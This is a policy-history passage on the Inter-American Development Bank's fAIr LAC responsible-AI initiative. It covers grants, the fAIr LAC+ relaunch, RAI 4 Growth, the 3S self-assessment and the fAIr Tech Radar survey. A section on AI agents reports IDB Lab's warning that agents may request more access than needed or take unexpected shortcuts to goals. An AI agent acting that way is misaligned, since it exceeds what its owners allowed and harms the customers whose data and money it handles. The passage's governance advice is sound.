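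The Inter-American Development Bank published the data science handbook with the OECD for the people who write the code. The bank presents it as practical help where ethical principles give only high-level guidance. Pombo had complained of much the same gap in 2020.

Moya-Sánchez and colleagues argue that frameworks and checklists for responsible AI are often too general and too static for health care, and that reducing the subject to a checklist risks neglecting continued monitoring. They cite medical checklists, not fAIr LAC's, but the objection applies to any self-assessment that a team completes once. RETINA-IA supports their argument, since its gaps in consent and responsibility came to light after an ethics committee had approved the protocol. The criticism applies less to Hermosilla's manual because it also covers execution and monitoring.

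### Sharing knowledge, and the follow-on grants

The initiative's website is narrower than the observatory planned in 2020, which was to include projects with no link to the IDB. Pages such as fAIr LAC's *Diabetic retinopathy* follow a standard form, much as planned, and describe the problem, the people it affects, the proposed use of AI and the main difficulties. But fAIr LAC defines its pilots as projects that the IDB and its partners developed, so a ministry could not use these pages to learn about projects developed without them.

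The survey by Gómez Mont and colleagues at C Minds came closer to that purpose. It covers 12 countries and was meant to document progress and relevant examples of AI for social good. But it was published in 2020 and could not be kept up to date with new projects, as an observatory would be.

fAIr LAC offered officials an open online course in Spanish on the principles, difficulties and opportunities of responsible AI in the public sector. The bank also joined seven other international organisations in setting up globalpolicy.ai, a portal for data, research and good practice in AI policy. The bank's *IDB and International Organizations Promote Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* lists the others as the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, the OECD, the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Bank Group.

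More money for pilots came on 14 April 2023, when the bank approved a grant of US$150,000, RG-T3638, which its project page now lists as closed. Early Warning System lists RG-T3840 with the same title, the same amount and nearly the same description, so these may be two grants or one grant under two numbers. The aim in both entries was to extend the original fAIr LAC project by deepening officials' and entrepreneurs' knowledge of AI in social services. The total was at most US$300,000, about a tenth of the budget for Jalisco.

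## fAIr LAC+ and the turn towards companies, late 2023 to 2026

The IDB relaunched the initiative as fAIr LAC+ in November 2023. BNamericas, a business news service, published the press release, *fAIr LAC+, an expanded platform to support the responsible use of artificial intelligence*, on 22 November. The bank and IDB Lab presented the new phase to the region's e-government leaders at their network's yearly meeting. The first audience was therefore officials who work on digital government across the state, a broader group than the health and education ministries the bank had in mind in 2019.

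The IDB described fAIr LAC+ as a "one-stop-shop" where countries could find advice, training and tools. It would work on regulation, the development and use of AI, and skills. The bank offered to help policymakers draft rules, to develop accelerator programmes for startups, and to support pilots and regulatory sandboxes. It also promised a Network of Centers of Excellence in AI Research and Development, through which countries could run joint projects and exchange researchers.

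### Which promises the bank kept

fAIr LAC+ broadened the 2020 plan's focus from social services to public services in general, and gave startups a larger role. It also gave regulation more prominence. Cabrol and colleagues had called self-regulation the key first step, while the 2023 announcement put regulation first among the three areas.

The bank also became less careful in its claims about inequality. In 2020 it presented a fall in inequality as a hope, but in 2023 it listed this among the "concrete and tangible gains" that countries could expect. Nothing in the pilots justified the change, since even RETINA-IA, the best documented, had no control group.

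Tools and training for startups followed the relaunch, and work for governments continued under other names. The clearest case is the IDB's *Accelerating AI Adoption in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a project with Korean funding. The bank authorised its outline on 26 January 2024, two months after the relaunch. The subtitle lists aligning regulations, deploying pilots and conducting training, which is almost the fAIr LAC+ programme. The project is for the bank's borrowing members, in particular Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Uruguay.

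There is no record of a sandbox under the fAIr LAC+ name, or of the Network of Centers of Excellence. The missing network matters more, because Scrollini had complained in 2019 that the region lacked AI centres.

### RAI 4 Growth

The largest project of the new phase, RAI 4 Growth (Responsible AI for Growth), is for companies. The IDB approved it on 9 September 2024. The IDB's project page, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean*, lists a total cost of US$3.2 million, slightly more than that of fAIr Jalisco. IDB Lab provides US$1.7 million as a grant from the Multilateral Investment Fund, and counterpart contributions make up the other US$1.5 million.

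Carrasco, Narita and colleagues set out the plan in a donors memorandum of the same title. The main executing agency is Adigital (the Spanish Association for the Digital Economy), a nonprofit with more than 500 digital companies as members. Adigital manages up to US$1.4 million of the grant, and IDB Lab manages the rest. The project is to last three years, starting in Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay.

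The beneficiaries of fAIr LAC's largest project are startups, smaller companies and investors. *RAI for Growth in LAC*, an early summary by IDB Lab, says the public sector "is not a direct intended beneficiary". IDB Lab had always worked with entrepreneurs, but this was a change for fAIr LAC, whose first project had been for social services.

| Component | Budget | Main activities | Planned results |
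|---|---|---|---|
| Building trust | US$511,010 | Campaigns, reports, public discussions | 5,000 participants |
| Skills | US$878,690 | Courses, training of trainers, mentoring | Certified trainers and an online "RAI Academy" |
| Tools, services and certifications | US$1,670,440 | Risk assessments, certificates, ways to measure results | 400 certifications or tests, 100 support organisations using responsible AI processes |

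Carrasco and colleagues want 250 companies that develop AI and 1,000 smaller firms that use it to adopt tools for assessing and reducing risk. They also aim for 350,000 women to use or benefit from products whose makers have taken steps against gender bias. The equivalent target for vulnerable people is only 3,000, although they count more than 180 million people in the region who cannot cover their basic needs.

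These targets count users but don't measure whether their lives improve. A lender could reach thousands of women simply by assessing a product they already use. In the third year, however, Adigital is to evaluate whether ethical criteria reduced bias and discrimination in selected pilots, which would be much better evidence.

The estimated cost of about US$500 per user is right only if the 5,000 people at events and courses count as users. If only the 1,350 companies and investors count, the budget comes to nearly US$2,400 each.

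### Does responsible AI make companies more competitive?

Carrasco and colleagues argue that responsible AI is good for business because customers are more willing to adopt AI they trust, firms that meet strict rules early can expand abroad more easily, and investors may come to prefer them. The memorandum cites a 2023 McKinsey survey in which only 21% of companies using AI had explicit policies on its use or measures against its risks.

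The point about expansion is the most convincing. A Chilean startup that wants to sell hiring software in Europe will have to meet European rules anyway, and designing for them from the start is cheaper than rebuilding the product later.

The evidence for the other points is weaker. Carrasco and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Capgemini that links consumers' trust to ethical AI, and a report by Adigital that links companies' better environmental, social and governance policies to lower capital costs. But good management may explain both the better policies and the lower costs.

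The bank's own experience is also less encouraging. In January 2025 Vargas, Muente Kunigami and colleagues published the *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group*, which includes lessons from projects. They report that companies developing AI often face trade-offs between ethics and competitiveness, and struggle to reconcile fairness and accountability with profit. Training helps companies that do not know about a risk much more than those that know but would lose money by acting on it.

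Carrasco and colleagues list "ethics washing" among the project's risks, along with the risk that companies will find a fault and choose not to correct it. They propose to check companies rigorously before certification, have third parties validate the results, and make support or finance conditional on corrections. These measures go further than the 2021 self-assessment and start to address the lack of a certified standard in fAIr LAC's toolbox.

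It is less clear whether Adigital is the right body to lead this. It has experience with online trust seals and already runs a certificate of algorithmic transparency, which the project will connect to fAIr LAC's tools and extend to gender bias and carbon emissions. But Adigital is an association of digital companies, it owns the original certificate, and some of the project's services are planned as paid products. It therefore has reasons to issue certificates as well as to refuse them, which makes the independence of the third parties important. Adigital also had no experience in the region and would rely on contacts that IDB Lab and fAIr LAC had built.

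### The bank's account of fAIr LAC's record

The memorandum contains the bank's fullest summary of what fAIr LAC had done by 2024. Besides the hubs, Carrasco and colleagues list a Chilean project with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez on the public procurement of ethical and transparent algorithms. They also list three projects that came out of a 2022 call on gender and AI:

- **Jobecam**, in Brazil, is a platform to reduce bias in hiring.
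- **Quipu**, in Colombia, uses alternative credit scoring for women who run very small businesses.
- **QuantilAI**, also in Colombia, automates the search for bias in algorithms.

The summary gives no figures for how well any of these worked, and it seems to overstate fAIr LAC's role in policy. Carrasco and colleagues write that fAIr LAC "developed" Colombia's ethical framework for AI and its national policy on digital transformation and AI, but the initiative's own page on Colombia describes support for the government's framework.

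Carrasco and colleagues concluded that pilots need commitment from both an organisation's leaders and its technical staff, and that teams should monitor ethical questions as part of ordinary project management. Both conclusions are consistent with the problems in Jalisco over school data and patients' consent. Vargas and colleagues add that AI projects in the region have trouble growing beyond the pilot stage, often because the organisations that should use the systems cannot integrate and maintain them.

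### 3S and fAIr Venture

fAIr LAC 3S is a self-assessment for startups and small and medium-sized companies. The letters stand for Solution, System and Society. Cruz, Mora and colleagues (2025) explain the model in *fAIr Tech Radar*. Solution is the product itself, including its reliability and any bias. System is the organisation around it, with its data, audits and the people who can intervene. Society is the effect on users and communities.

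Suppose a startup sells software for scoring loan applicants. Under Solution, it would check whether the scores are as accurate for women with little credit history as for other applicants, and whether it can explain a refusal. Under System, it would decide who can overrule a score and who can access applicants' financial data. Under Society, it would consider whether lenders might use the software to shut out people who have never had a bank account. According to IDB Lab's April 2026 article *From Building AI to Controlling It*, the company then turns the risks it finds into changes to the product and its management.

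fAIr Venture is for investors, and helps them look for AI risks in the companies they fund. They would see the same faults in the loan software as possible fines, bad publicity or operational failures. Like the 2021 guide for entrepreneurs, it relies on investors' power to withhold money. Vargas and colleagues found that some investors in the region had begun to check for AI risks, but that many lacked the expertise to do it well. How fAIr Venture weighs one risk against another is unclear.

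IDB Lab can also use its own money in this way. Vargas and colleagues report that IDB Lab first assesses the risks of AI systems that potential beneficiaries use, then sets requirements based on the result. This is a stronger safeguard than a questionnaire that a company may ignore.

fAIr LAC planned a network of outside experts for harder cases. IDB's *Solicitud de manifestaciones de interés*, the call for an organisation to run the network, sets aside US$89,000 over three years, including US$59,000 for experts' fees. With cohorts of about 20, each expert would receive about US$983. Each could be given up to six cases and would be expected to join at least one event a year, so companies can expect brief advice but hardly a thorough audit.

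IDB Lab says it has applied fAIr LAC's tools in "numerous" real cases in finance, employment and health care, and found problems such as discrimination in credit scoring. It doesn't say how many cases there were or name the companies, so it is hard to judge how much difference the tools made. The tools are still changing, and the project page lists a procurement notice for conceptual work on 3S in April 2025 and another for a technical update a year later.

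### The fAIr Tech Radar

The Radar, published in November 2025, surveys how companies use AI and how responsibly they do so. IDB Lab produced it with Universidad de los Andes and NTT DATA, a technology company that sells consulting services. Cruz and colleagues surveyed 75 companies in nine countries and scored them from 1 ("unaware") to 5 ("leader"). They also compared the answers with ALTAI, a European list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

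The average score was 2.9. Cruz and colleagues also calculated a separate index of responsible practices for companies of different sizes:

| Type of company | Definition | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fewer than 10 employees | 2.53 |
| Small | Up to 50 employees | 2.41 |
| Medium | 51 to 250 employees | 3.06 |
| Large | More than 250 employees | 3.19 |
| Corporate | Multinational or diversified groups | 2.55 |

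Cruz and colleagues attribute the corporate groups' low score to bureaucracy, which slows the local use of global policies. They may be right, but the 75 companies are split into five categories, with an average of only 15 in each. Their correlations for the seven ALTAI requirements range from 0.01 to 0.18, which could easily be due to chance in a sample this small, although correlations would also miss a pattern in which scores rise with company size and then fall.

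Among the three parts of the 3S model, companies scored highest on Solution (3.1), followed by System (2.9) and Society (2.5). Cruz and colleagues conclude that firms are adopting AI faster than they are learning to govern it. This is plausible, since only 58% of the companies had formal measures of how traceable and explainable their systems were. But the detailed scores complicate the conclusion, because companies scored higher under System than under Solution on all three ALTAI requirements that have scores under both (transparency, diversity and human oversight).

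The main weakness of the scale is that it partly measures AI adoption. The Solution score depends in part on how much a company invests in AI and how widely it uses it, and the top level is for companies with AI at the core of their business. A company can therefore raise its score by using more AI, and one with good reasons not to use any may score 1. This makes the average of 2.9 a weaker measure of responsibility than the index's name suggests.

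The companies also responded to an open call and assessed themselves. Cruz and colleagues warn that companies more interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part, and call the results exploratory. The Radar is a reasonable first look at 75 companies but a poor basis for ranking the region's firms.

### AI agents and who answers for them

The 2020 plan dealt mostly with models built for a single task. By 2026 IDB Lab was also worried about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps, making decisions and using other software along the way. In its April 2026 article, IDB Lab warns that agents may ask for more access than they need, find unexpected shortcuts to a goal, or interact with other systems in ways their developers did not foresee.

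Generative AI had also become common among the startups that fAIr LAC wanted to reach. IDB's later study *Startups x AI* puts adoption of generative AI at 85% among startups that already use AI, compared with 75% for predictive AI.

IDB Lab argues that such systems are now easy to build but hard to control. Suppose a small online shop gives an agent access to customer records and payments to handle refunds. The owner should decide beforehand which records it may open, how large a refund it can make without approval, and who checks what it has done. Working out what went wrong is much harder if the owner waits until the agent has sent money to the wrong people.

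IDB Lab wants companies to settle these matters at the design stage, with stricter controls where the risk is greater, and to revise the controls as the system changes. This sensible advice partly answers the objection that a checklist is too static. It leaves open whether the shop, the firm that built the agent or the supplier of the underlying model must pay when an agent causes harm. Vargas and colleagues had called for laws that divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, which a company's internal rules cannot do for a customer who loses money.

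### Who runs fAIr LAC now

fAIr LAC began with Pombo's team in the Social Sector Department. The team that prepared RAI 4 Growth came mostly from IDB Lab and included no one from that department. Its link to the bank's public-sector work was Arturo Muente Kunigami of the Innovation in Citizen Services Division, or ICS, which also appears in bank documents as Institutional Capacity of the State. The IDB's call for the expert network names César Rosales as fAIr LAC's coordinator.

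Some people from the initiative's earlier years were also involved in this phase. Narita, who had spoken for IDB Lab at the early webinar in Uruguay, was on the RAI 4 Growth team. Marcelo Cabrol, the former manager of the Social Sector Department, wrote the Radar's foreword as IDB Lab's chief strategy officer. His move may help to explain why the initiative's centre shifted to IDB Lab, but no document states this.

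Pombo's later role appears to have been much smaller. Vargas and colleagues name her as one of 25 members of the team behind the 2025 framework, and she does not appear in the RAI 4 Growth team or the Radar's credits. It is unclear when or why she stopped leading fAIr LAC.

Fernando Vargas and Muente Kunigami led the framework, which covers the whole IDB Group. Its catalogue entry lists ICS and the Competitiveness, Technology and Innovation Division as the units behind it. The framework's three pillars are institutions and governance, data and infrastructure, and people. They are close to the three areas of fAIr LAC+, but put more emphasis on computing power, internet access and data. Sandboxes appear again, in a list of possible work.

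Vargas and colleagues planned to turn fAIr LAC+ into a "Group-wide coordination mechanism" for AI. That mechanism is hard to see in the later record. Everyone on the Korean-funded project's team is from the ICS division except one lawyer. Muente Kunigami and his colleague Miguel Porrúa lead another regional IDB project, RG-T4762 from 2025. Neither project has fAIr LAC in its name. The bank could still coordinate internally without a common label, but governments looking for the promised one-stop-shop would find several projects under different names.

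The "+" is also used less now. Carrasco and colleagues wrote plain "fAIr LAC" in 2024, less than a year after the relaunch. Vargas and colleagues used the "+" for their plans in January 2025, and Cruz and colleagues used it once in November 2025. IDB Lab left it out of the April 2026 article, which calls fAIr LAC "our initiative".

fAIr LAC is therefore still active, but mostly as IDB Lab's work with startups and investors. RAI 4 Growth, which also goes by the name IAméricas, is its main project. The IDB lists it as in implementation, with a progress report from December 2025 and procurement documents up to April 2026. Counted from its approval, the three years of work run until September 2027.
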